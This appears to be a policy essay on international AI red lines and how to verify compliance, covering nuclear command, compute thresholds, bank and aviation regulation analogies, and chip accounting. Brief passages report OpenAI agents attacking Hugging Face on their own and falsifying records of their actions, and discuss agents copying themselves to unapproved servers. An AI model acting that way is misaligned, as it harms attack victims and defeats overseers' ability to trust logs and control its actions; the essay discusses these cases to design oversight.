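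The sentence rules out a machine that decides by itself to launch. It leaves both countries free to use AI to detect missiles, choose targets and advise the president, and it defines neither "human control" nor "decision". The Soviet Union's Perimeter system suggests how much this could permit. By most accounts, if the system detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with Moscow, it would pass the power to launch to a few duty officers in a bunker. Humans would formally make the decision, but a machine would have put it in front of them. The organisers of the Global Call therefore overstate the agreement when they describe it as already covering "critical command-and-control decisions".

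A year later the UN General Assembly tried a wider version in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a non-binding resolution that covers command, control and communications systems for nuclear weapons as a whole. In committee, 118 states voted for the draft, nine voted against and 44 abstained, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained, so China apparently abstained.

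The evidence does not clearly show that nuclear states accept narrow red lines and reject wide ones. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use, which is nearly as wide as the resolution. The United States had also changed governments since Lima. On a companion resolution about military AI, the American delegation warned of "a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The three Western states may have objected less to the rule than to the Assembly telling them to follow it.

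### Why rivals can agree on a prohibition

States can agree to forbid something without agreeing on why. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, called such a settlement an *incompletely theorized agreement* in a 1995 article with that title. In one of his examples, people all want to protect an endangered species. Some believe that humans have duties to nature, others that the species keeps an ecosystem stable, and others that it might one day yield a medicine. They can pass a law together if it does not have to settle which reason is correct. Sunstein saw a social benefit in this, because people who lose an argument about one case lose only that case and are not told that their deepest beliefs are wrong.

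The sentence from Lima fits his description closely because it gives no reasons, so people can support it without accepting one another's politics. An American official could support human control of nuclear launches because the president is elected and answers for the decision. A Chinese official could support it because the Communist Party insists on absolute command of the army. Chinese diplomats also speak of the danger of losing control of AI. MIRI, an American research institute that wants a halt to the most advanced AI development, collected official Chinese remarks in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), including a call to ensure that "mankind has the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". Someone in either country might support human control because they remember 1983, when Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles and the duty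 officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French Center for AI Safety and helped organise the Global Call, gave a popular version of the argument at its launch. He said that countries that can't yet agree on what they want to do with AI must at least agree on what it must never do (HOLO, *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025).

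The reasons start to matter when a new case comes up. Suppose an AI system warns a president of an attack, recommends a launch and leaves four minutes to decide. Someone who cares about accountability may be satisfied because the president gives the order, but someone who worries about machine error will not be, because a false alarm could still start a war. The Lima sentence does not resolve this case. Sunstein accepted that agreements of this kind are poor guides to cases nobody had discussed, and most of the interesting cases in nuclear command are of that sort.

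The American philosopher John Rawls was more concerned with whether such agreements last. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he described an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles, each for moral reasons from their own outlook. They keep their commitments even when their own side grows stronger. He contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, such as a treaty between two states with opposed interests. Each state keeps the treaty while the balance of power makes that worthwhile, but is ready to drop it if circumstances change in its favour.

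This suggests a test for the nuclear line. Suppose China built a launch system that was faster and more reliable than any general, and its leaders knew that the United States couldn't match it. They would no longer have a reason to keep the promise if they had made it only out of fear of American automation, but they would still have one if they also insist that the Party must command its weapons. The United States had a domestic reason too, since its policy already kept a human in charge of nuclear use before the Lima meeting. The nuclear line therefore seems more stable than an ordinary bargain. However, outsiders can only infer the motives, and Rawls had in mind citizens who share a constitution, not governments that aim missiles at each other. A treaty limit on the size of training runs would almost certainly be a modus vivendi, because each party would keep to it only while the others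 did.

### Stauffacher's three layers

Stauffacher, whose distinction between kinds of sovereign AI came up earlier, turns this idea into a design for institutions. His proposal of July 2026 sorts AI rules into three layers:

- A binding core covers loss of human control over the most advanced systems and the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. It applies only to systems that took more computation to train than a set threshold, which he would place somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and that have also shown capabilities well beyond earlier models.
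- Voluntary technical cooperation covers shared testing methods, incident-report formats, documentation standards and mutual recognition of assessments.
- National discretion covers everything else, including deployment, content, data, procurement and industrial policy.

Stauffacher argues that a promise to avoid outcomes that would endanger every country's development does not meaningfully constrain any country's development. This is persuasive about outcomes, but a treaty would have to forbid the steps that lead to them. He gives far more detail on which systems his binding core would cover than on what their developers would have to do. The core could include a duty to report a large training run or a duty to stop one, and these would limit sovereignty to very different degrees.

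The boundaries also need to be clearer. "Military harm" could include every weapon that contains software, which is too broad for a narrow red line, and the major powers would refuse it. Mutual recognition does not fit easily in the voluntary layer, because a country that accepts foreign certificates is exposed to the foreign tester's mistakes.

### The comparison with systemically important banks

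Stauffacher's model is the regulation of large banks after the 2008 financial crisis. In his account, governments agreed on shared standards for banks whose failure would endanger the global system and left the rest of banking to national law.

Parts of the comparison with bank regulation fit well. In November 2011 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, published its first list of global systemically important banks, naming 29. The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors, designed the scoring, which rates each large bank on its size, cross-border business, links to other financial institutions, complexity and how hard it would be to replace. Stauffacher's summary omits cross-border business, the factor that best supports his case. Supervisors can then adjust the score by judgement. Listed banks must hold extra capital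 of at least 1% of their risk-weighted assets. A compute threshold combined with tests of what a model can do would use a similar mix of numbers and judgement.

The Basel banking standards are a precedent for shared rules that each government enacts for itself, which are much less binding than a treaty. Under the Basel Committee's charter, its decisions "do not have legal force". A Basel standard binds a bank only when a government writes it into national law, and governments change the standards when they do so. In 2015 the Federal Reserve adopted a stricter formula than Basel's for the largest American banks. The EU and Britain delayed parts of a later Basel package until 2027, partly because the United States had not yet applied it.

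The Basel III package, which followed the financial crisis, sets minimum capital for all internationally active banks, not just the biggest, and many countries outside the Basel Committee have copied it. Governments have harmonised financial rules much more than the three-layer model would allow.

Credit Suisse was on the list of global systemically important banks when it collapsed in March 2023. The Swiss authorities had a plan for winding it down, drawn up under the shared standards, but instead used emergency powers to arrange a takeover by UBS, another Swiss bank. That may have been the right choice, given the state of the markets that weekend. But a government facing an AI emergency might also set aside the response it had agreed with its treaty partners, without warning them first.

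Soft standards spread in banking because banks need foreign lenders and foreign licences, and a regulator abroad can refuse a licence to a bank from a badly supervised country. Bank supervisors also already had staff and access to banks' accounts. Few governments have anything comparable for AI developers. The IDAIS proposal to tie market access to an audit of national rules would create some similar pressure, though American companies hold most of the market and many customers would be reluctant to exclude them.

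### How thresholds drift

How quickly a fixed compute threshold goes out of date depends on how fast developers become more efficient. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, then matching a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP requires, after *t* years,

C(t) = 10²⁶ / 3ᵗ

If the computation needed to match a given model falls threefold each year, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations could be matched with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years and with less than 10²⁵ a few weeks later. A developer could then match the models that worried the negotiators without reaching a treaty threshold of 10²⁶. If the treaty were reviewed every five years, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its threshold would be 243 times too high by the first review.

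The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, or fallen nearly threefold a year, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months per halving. At the rates in that range, a requirement of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to between 3.6 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years.

Epoch has found that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year since 2010. The assumptions in this table are fourfold growth a year and a largest run of 10²⁶ FLOP when the treaty starts.

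| Years after the treaty starts | FLOP needed to match a model that took 10²⁶ at the start | FLOP in the largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.4 × 10²⁷ |

After three years, a compute threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would miss efficient models as capable as the ones it was meant to cover, and it would catch ordinary models trained with a sixty-fourth of the computation used for the largest. Negotiators would have to lower the number over time to keep covering a dangerous ability, or raise it to cover only the frontier.

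The Basel score avoids part of this problem because it measures each bank's share of a total for the world's biggest banks, so it moves with the system. An AI treaty could similarly cover any training run within a tenth of the largest so far. That rule would follow the frontier without renegotiation, but it would stop covering older models even though they remained just as able to help someone make a pathogen.

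Stauffacher's second condition, capability well beyond the state of the art, has the same weakness. It would cover the first company to build a model that can design a new disease, but not a rival that matched it six months later, because the state of the art would have moved. The treaty should name the ability itself. It might also need a separate compute threshold for specialised models. Biden's 2023 order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general one, because a small model of that kind can still be dangerous.

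Stauffacher would have the UN's scientific panel on AI revise the thresholds. The panel could do this quickly but would have real power over which companies the rules reach. As a compromise, an AI treaty could follow the Montreal Protocol. The Protocol's members can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Members of an AI treaty could likewise adjust a compute threshold by vote, while any new red line would require ratification.

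### Are the lines too vague?

In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met privately in London to discuss red lines. The organisers' account, The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), includes several objections about vagueness. Participants observed that companies already use AI to help improve AI, so any limit on self-improvement would fall at an arbitrary point on a continuous scale. They also doubted that an inspector could tell real human control from an officer who approves whatever the machine suggests.

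*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests a method for drawing such lines. Drafters identify conduct that is definitely acceptable and conduct that is definitely not, then use particular cases to narrow the grey area between them. For self-copying, an engineer may order a backup, but an agent may not move its weights to an unapproved rented server. The grey area might include an agent that is told to keep a hospital's booking service running and starts a second copy of itself when the first one crashes. Drafters could settle that case by requiring the operator to list in advance the machines on which the agent may run.

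Small differences in wording can change whether a company crosses a red line. IDAIS requires human approval and assistance for a system to improve itself. A company that told its agents to design the next model and then left them alone would have given approval but no assistance, so it would cross the line. The Global Call's example requires only authorisation, so the same company would comply with it.

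July's break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of the red line on cyberattacks. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack by themselves, but it is unclear whether the losses were "serious". Setting a damage threshold would settle the question, and California's law already uses a billion dollars of damage in one of its definitions, but choosing the figure is a political decision. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article published by Tsinghua University, Dong warns against expecting verification to remove politics from decisions about where to draw red lines.

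The OECD post has a more serious problem than vagueness. It puts the burden on developers to prove in advance, as a nuclear operator must, that their systems will not cross a line, and it concedes that for many current language models they "probably" cannot. To be 95% confident that a model breaks a rule less than once in a million attempts, a tester needs about three million attempts without a failure. Even that covers only ordinary use, because people trying to defeat the safeguards will search for an attempt that works. Under that standard of proof, a red line against helping with biological weapons would keep most of today's models off the market.

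Supporters may welcome this, and the post argues that public safety should set the standard, regardless of what developers can currently achieve. But a government that thought it was signing a ban on one rare behaviour would have stopped its whole AI industry. A treaty has to define the standard of proof as carefully as the red line itself. A workable version might require strong safeguards, outside testing and a duty to withdraw any model that fails, and demand near-certain proof only for systems that could copy themselves beyond human control.

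### Do the lines tend to multiply?

The lists have grown, from five lines at IDAIS in March 2024 to ten examples in the Global Call. The London session produced lines in seven areas, including courts, critical infrastructure and policing. One would reject good intentions as a justification for collecting data on whole populations, which might apply to a health ministry that pools its patient records to find disease outbreaks. The Future Society says the lines drew notable support but not full consensus, and the participants were not negotiating for governments.

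The Global Call's organisers report that the same six areas of risk emerged independently at every workshop, and they see this as convergence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the organisers convened the workshops themselves, around a campaign that had already named most of those risks.

A treaty can guard against the expansion of its scope by listing specific forbidden acts instead of areas of risk. A panel could interpret an area such as "loss of control" broadly, as it could a standard such as "adequately safe", but it would have little room to extend a ban on copying to unapproved computers. Requiring ratification for every addition would protect a state that disagrees with the majority, and a clause reserving all other matters to national law would help in a dispute. Members could still use a narrow treaty to press each other for more, as they would in any forum.

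Exemptions can also shrink a red line. London participants expected governments to claim national-security exemptions, arguing that a rival must not win the race. A treaty that forbade companies to release self-copying agents but let armies build them would not cover the developers with the most reason to take risks. If the parties cannot accept a line for their own armed forces, they are better off saying so in the treaty than leaving others to discover it.

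### What about the harms that narrow lines leave out?

Many governments worry less about an escaped AI system than about a triage model that can't process Kinyarwanda, or call-centre jobs lost to automation. A treaty confined to catastrophes addresses neither problem. It also suits the states that lead in AI, because it leaves their prices, export controls and content rules alone.

One reason narrow red lines can sit above different national rules is that each state remains free to act on harms the treaty leaves out. Rwanda, for example, can test models in Kinyarwanda and reject the ones that fail without anyone's permission. Some omitted harms cross borders, and existing law may address these better than a new list. More than 170 states have joined a UN protocol that requires them to make child sexual abuse material a crime, and they could confirm that it covers images made by AI without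 reopening what AI may do in general. The London participants mostly preferred this route for the near term. They wanted governments to put red lines into procurement, finance and sector rules without waiting for a universal treaty.

That does not help with access to the technology, which Stauffacher regards as the deciding issue. He expects most countries to refuse a binding regime if the countries already ahead appear to be stopping others from catching up. He proposes combining the limits in one bargain with help to adapt open models and with regional computing centres. The Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar exchange, offering peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up the weapons, but many developing countries think the nuclear powers never kept their side of it. Stauffacher therefore wants the help to be funded and provided early.

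Countries without AI developers have something to trade, at least on self-copying. An agent that escapes can run on a rented server in any other country with a data centre, where the government of the country that trained it has no authority. That government would need local officials to find the copy and switch it off, probably within hours. Those officials would need training, the legal power to act and staff on call at night, and their governments could reasonably ask the United States and China to pay for all of this.

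## Checking compliance without unlimited inspection

A red line that nobody can check favours any party that secretly breaks it. Suppose the United States and China agree that no AI system may copy itself without authorisation. The United States could not tell whether a laboratory in Hangzhou was complying without an inspection, and the inspectors might also learn how the laboratory trains its models and what it sells to the army. American companies would object to Chinese inspectors for the same reasons.

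Governments can accept some risk of cheating as long as cheating would leave a state worse off. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) treats perfect verification as impossible. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that compliance becomes the sensible choice. In the earlier ten-state example, a state that secretly relaxed its rules gained €157 million a year. If discovery would cost it €1 billion in lost trade and cooperation, a 16% yearly chance of detection is enough to deter it. But a government that expects the leader in AI to dominate everyone else might cheat even if detection were very likely, because no trade penalty could outweigh that advantage.

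### Counting nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves the details of inspection to separate agreements between each member and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model AI treaty from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that an AI treaty also leave details to separate agreements, since negotiators will have to revise numbers such as compute thresholds.

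Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compare the accounts with the stock. They weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. The agency aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, the amount it associates with a first bomb, within about a month if the plutonium is ready for use in a weapon. Inspectors can do most of this by measuring material, without studying how a plant works.

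The method was good at checking what states declared. But Iraq passed its inspections through the 1980s while running a secret weapons programme, and the IAEA learned its scale only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary extra agreement now in force in about 140 states. These states must also declare related research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit undeclared places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that reveal microscopic traces of uranium. The host state may restrict what they see to protect commercial secrets or knowledge that would help others build weapons.

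The United States did not have to accept inspections, because the treaty lets it keep its weapons. But West Germany and Japan had complained that inspections would burden their nuclear industries while American competitors escaped, so in 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civil plants too. The US Additional Protocol, in force since January 2009, continues this policy. It excludes access to "activities with direct national security significance to the United States" and to associated places and information. In practice, the US government decides what that covers.

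This exclusion does little harm to the nuclear regime, because everyone knows that the United States has the bomb. It would do much more harm to an AI red line that bound armed forces, because rivals would not know what the excluded sites held. Governments are already writing similar exclusions into their AI laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that carve-outs for defence and national security recur across its sample. Any rules that apply instead often go unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether they exist.

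Critics also doubt that the nuclear treaty worked. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* points out that four more countries have acquired the bomb since the treaty began, and gives American security guarantees more credit for restraining the rest. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, so they had not promised to give up the weapons. North Korea did join, but in 1992 inspectors' plutonium samples contradicted its declaration. After it refused access to two suspect sites, the agency reported it to the Security Council in 1993. It tested a bomb in 2006. Inspection had exposed the cheating, but other governments still had to decide what to do about it.

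### Managed access in chemical plants

Chemical inspectors have a harder job, because the ingredients of nerve gas also go into pesticides, plastics and medicines. The organisation that runs the Chemical Weapons Convention inspects roughly 240 industrial sites in a normal year, most of them private factories with trade secrets to protect.

The convention handles this through *managed access*, a set of limits on what inspectors see. During an inspection demanded by another state, the host may cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms. If the host blocks access to something, it must try to show by other means that it is not hiding a weapon. Inspectors can also set their chemical analyser to recognise only substances relevant to the convention, so that it can detect a precursor of sarin without revealing the recipe for a company's new drug.

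On paper, the convention's inspection rules go further than those of any other weapons treaty. Any member may demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member's territory, and the host cannot refuse. The organisation's executive council can stop the request only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Yet no member demanded one in the convention's first 28 years. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence, would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and could expect the other side to demand an inspection in return. The US Congress also weakened the rule in 1998 by authorising the president to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, a right the convention does not give its members.

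Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, routine inspections have achieved more than challenge inspections, which no member has ever requested. By July 2023 members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Syria, which joined in 2013, kept some weapons back, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017. The right to request a challenge inspection may have deterred other members from cheating, but nobody can show that it did.

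### The abandoned biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to add compliance checks. The 2001 draft required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and accept randomly chosen visits, and it provided for investigations of suspected breaches. That July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and company secrets at risk. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the group has not met since.

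Mahley had a point about detection, because a few grams of bacteria can grow into a large stock within days and the same tank can produce a vaccine or a weapon. Inspectors have no equivalent of the missing 8 kilograms of plutonium to look for. But his objection applied to any feasible inspection, and the other members did not go ahead without the United States, which had the largest biotechnology industry. In September 2025, 24 years after George W. Bush's administration rejected the protocol, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would pioneer an AI system to verify the convention.

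Frontier AI resembles both cases. Training a model takes tens of thousands of chips, which inspectors could count as they count nuclear material. But once the model is trained, anyone who obtains its weights can copy them about as easily as a laboratory can grow more bacteria.

### Auditing the regulator

Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* argues that aviation is a better model for AI than nuclear weapons, because governments restricted nuclear technology from the start, whereas AI, like flying, is already part of daily life. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited states' oversight of their airlines since 1999. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how auditors examine a state's aviation law, its licensing and how it resolves safety problems. They can publicly flag a "significant safety concern"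 if the state cannot properly supervise its airlines. Airlines deal only with their own regulator, so their secrets stay within the country.

ICAO does not punish anyone, but other governments act on its standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) itself assesses foreign regulators against those standards, and a country that fails generally cannot add flights to the United States. ICAO flagged Thailand in June 2015, the FAA downgraded it that December, and Thailand regained its FAA rating only in April 2025. ICAO also organises help. After a 2016 audit found problems in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials.

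A regulator can do well in an audit that misses its mistakes. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX after letting Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* blames the pressure to catch up with Airbus for Boeing's decision to hide the aircraft's limitations, and warns that competition in AI is far more intense. A government that relies on AI companies to test their own models could make the same mistake as the FAA and still pass an audit.

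### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would do for AI roughly what ICAO does for aviation. National regulators would license companies, and the organisation would certify states, checking whether each had put the common standards into law and could enforce them.

Each member would ban imports of products whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified state, and could also refuse to export chips to that state. Certification could require members to impose these bans. Normally, each government hopes that another will make the political effort to punish a rule-breaker. Here the bans would already be in national law, so members would have to make an effort to spare the offender. However, the arrangement could break down if an important market left.

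A certified state might have to license three things:

- Frontier models trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would describe the training, data and hardware to the regulator beforehand, and they or a third party would assess the risks.
- Companies that train models with more than a set amount of computation, on condition that they can keep those models secure.
- Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Operators would account for every chip, refuse unlicensed customers and report anyone training a frontier model.

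The thresholds are only illustrations, and developers have already exceeded them. Training Apertus, the Swiss public model, took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so two universities would have needed a licence under the 2023 threshold. The important cost to a state is a regulator that can understand what companies tell it. A small state could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf while keeping its own power to penalise them. Kenya could still set its own limit on missed emergencies in a triage model, because certification would cover only the common minimum.

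The proposal protects secrets better than international inspection would, though not completely. The organisation's staff would have to understand the newest methods to write good standards, and a government could place a spy among them. Members might also disagree about what the standards were for. The permanent members of the Security Council all want to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, but Trager and colleagues concede that these states have no equally clear common interest in AI. They suggest reserving board seats for the states most advanced in AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. This might persuade the United States and China to join, but it would give them more influence over everyone else's rules. Two of the paper's twelve contributors worked for Microsoft, which would probably prefer its national regulator to an international one.

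### A standards body without inspectors

Robert Trager (2026) returned to the idea in Foreign Affairs on 3 December. He sees little hope that the United States and China will now agree on a binding treaty about the pace of AI development. He proposes a standards body that governments could set up within months through a summit declaration.

His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit communiqué. It judges whether governments' laws and regulators stop money laundering, without sending inspectors into banks, and puts countries that fall short on a grey or black list. Banks then avoid the listed countries, because a mistake with a risky customer can bring enormous fines and cut a bank off from dollar payments. Membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply the standards.

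The AI body would publish its standards and list the states that failed to meet them. Trager's examples of standards include a ban on models that pose serious biological risks, compulsory outside evaluation, and a rule that AI may build its successors only under strict supervision and only if people can stop the process. The body could check whether the United States makes companies report incidents by reading American laws and executive orders. It would also collect data from companies that rent out computing power and from developers who agreed to share it. Members would trade AI technology only with states that met the standards. The Netherlands could withhold lithography machines from a listed country, and South Korea could withhold memory chips.

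Reading a country's laws is easy and doesn't embarrass its government, but it has the same weakness as nuclear inspections before 1991, which focused on what states declared. The FATF now also grades whether a country's rules work in practice. An AI body would need to do the same, starting with the United States. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* criticizes the lack of clarity about which American agency judges whether companies keep their recent safety commitments and what would count as breaking them, so an auditor might have trouble identifying which regulator to assess.

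The executives who met the G7 leaders at Évian wanted a standards body too. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* quotes one of them asking for a "U.S.-led standards body", and welcomes the offer if governments can enforce the result. American leadership would make the body easier for Washington to join and harder for Beijing. Trager's version leaves enforcement to national governments, which is also a problem. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, which he co-wrote, found nationally enforced standards promising for the use of AI but less viable where countries are racing to the bottom. If the United States and China are in such a race, the body may do most good among countries that already want the rules.

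In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published in Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. This is most plausible for procedures, since an auditor can establish that a company secured its model weights or ran a required test before release. Finding out everything the model can do is much harder.

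### What outsiders can check in late 2026

Three kinds of evidence are available or close to it.

| Method | What it reveals | What it misses | Who must consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting for chips and large data centres | How much computation a country could use for training | What the chips are doing, smuggled chips, small efficient runs | Governments of the chip-making states for sales records, and the host state for visits |
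| Evaluators inside companies | Unreleased models, security practices, accidents | Whatever the company hides, and every company that has no evaluators | The company, and in practice its home government |
| Reports by national institutes | What a particular model did in tests | Models nobody submits, and behaviour that appears only in use | The developer, unless the law compels it, and the government that decides what to publish |

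Chips can be counted, as plutonium can, because frontier AI depends on "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure", as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts it, and nearly all the best chips come from a few factories. If a chip does about 400 trillion useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, a developer would need about 32,000 of them, using about 45 megawatts, to complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A data centre with 1,000 chips would take about eight years.

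The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues that no outsider could verify a slowdown in China, because AI development gives off no gas for a satellite to detect. But satellites can photograph the power lines and cooling equipment that a 45-megawatt data centre needs. The argument is stronger when applied to what the centre is used for, since one that trains a forbidden model looks the same from above as one that answers customers' questions.

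To find that out, inspectors need information from the chips themselves. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips keep tamper-proof records of snapshots of the model they are training. The developer would later show how the run had progressed, and inspectors would repeat short parts of it to check that the results matched the records. Like the chemical analyser, this could let inspectors answer a narrow question without seeing everything else. If 5% of the chips in a centre were working on a hidden run, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Inspectors would have to check often, because a 90-day run could start and finish between annual visits.

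But sampling works only in buildings that inspectors know about. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. The top of that range would be enough for several runs of the size described above, if one buyer could gather the chips in one place. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a much stricter treaty that relies on chip tracking. According to the paper, the checks would be sufficient if governments adopted them today, but progress in AI is likely to weaken them, and the political will does not yet exist.

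Chip accounting would be useful even if only a few governments agreed to it. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. Records from the United States and China would therefore cover about 90% of it, but the other 148 or so states with an interest in the result could not compel either country to provide them.

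Evaluators working inside AI companies can see things that satellites cannot. OpenAI wrote in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that it saw early signs of AI speeding up its own development, which outsiders could not have measured. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent reviewers inside AI companies as the first step in a plan that ends with global agreements. Some companies have since begun giving evaluators the same access as staff, according to Regroup Playbook. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that on-site inspectors could question employees, examine hardware and direct AI agents to search company records for violations.

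The last suggestion needs care because, according to Trager, the OpenAI agents behind the attack on Hugging Face found a way to falsify the records of what they had done. If the inspected systems can alter the logs, inspectors need a copy those systems cannot reach and should not depend on the same company's agents to read it.

Companies also measure risk differently. The Korea Times reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model needs extra caution, but they share no benchmark. An evaluator can therefore confirm that a company kept its own rule, but not whether it is safer than its competitor. An American evaluator's word also would not reassure Beijing. Wagman's main objection to Amodei's first step is that it settles doubts inside a laboratory but not those between rival states.

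Negotiators could borrow from managed access. A team from a country that both sides trust, perhaps Singapore or Switzerland, could work inside laboratories in California and Hangzhou and send each government only the answers to agreed questions, such as whether any agent had copied itself to an outside computer. Both companies and both governments would have to let the team in. In September, Washington asked American developers to withhold new models from Britain's institute, its closest partner, which suggests that getting this access would be hard.

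National institutes have similar access problems but publish more. Countries without their own testers can learn from the institutes' reports what a model can do. Most developers submit models voluntarily, although the AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model on the EU market. If a company uses a model only internally, an institute abroad may never hear of it. A report also covers one version on particular dates, and the company may change the model the following week. Rival countries will be suspicious of one another's reports unless a second institute can repeat the tests.

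Used together, these three methods make cheating harder than any one of them does, but they can all fail for the same reason. A secret military data centre running an unreported model would escape all three, so the chance of detection is lower than the 78% that three independent methods would give if each had a 40% chance of catching a violation. The methods are therefore much more likely to catch a company evading its own government than a government evading a treaty.

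### Market access as coercion

If uncertified states lose access to markets and chips, critics can object that those states' consent to the rules means little. The FATF's record gives this objection some force. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper estimated that grey-listing a country reduces its foreign capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. The FATF put Kenya on the list in February 2024. It never listed the United States, although it found in 2016 that the country did not comply with its standard on revealing who owns companies.

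Any government may refuse to import a product it considers unsafe, and agreeing with others to refuse it does not take away that right. The excluded state keeps its own law and can sell elsewhere. It already faces worse treatment, since in June Washington cut off every foreign user of two models without publishing a standard that anyone could have met. A certification body would at least tell a state in advance what it had to do.

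This defence is more convincing for import bans than for export bans. An import ban deprives a country's chatbot makers of foreign customers, but an export ban on chips may destroy its whole AI industry. The members could reduce the pressure by publishing the criteria, paying for assistance, allowing several years to comply and giving every member a vote on the standards. They would also have to list powerful states that failed, because otherwise the system would coerce only weak ones.

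PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with the EU, make access to their combined markets depend on testing and independent audits. Companies would want to keep those customers. But members may be unable to enforce the rule against the United States, because if it failed the test they would have to give up American models, cloud services and chips, on which most of them depend. Trager expects Washington and Beijing to join if their trading partners do, and Dutch and Korean suppliers give those partners some leverage. Washington has leverage too, because the most advanced machines made by the Dutch company ASML contain a light source made in San Diego.

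### Models that anyone can download

An import ban cannot stop people from downloading a model. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that many advanced models are easy to download, copy and modify. If a company in an uncertified state publishes the weights of a dangerous model, users in every certified state can download them the same day, and no inspector can recall the copies. Modifying a model can also remove the safeguards that an institute tested.

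Certification can still apply before publication, because the chip accounts and licences would cover training. After publication, anyone who wants to run thousands of copies at once needs a data centre, whose operator could be required to report suspicious customers. Open weights also make testing easier, because any institute can test the model without asking the company or its government. The checks on training weaken as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, as assumed earlier, then in three years a few thousand of today's chips could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model after a month or two of training.

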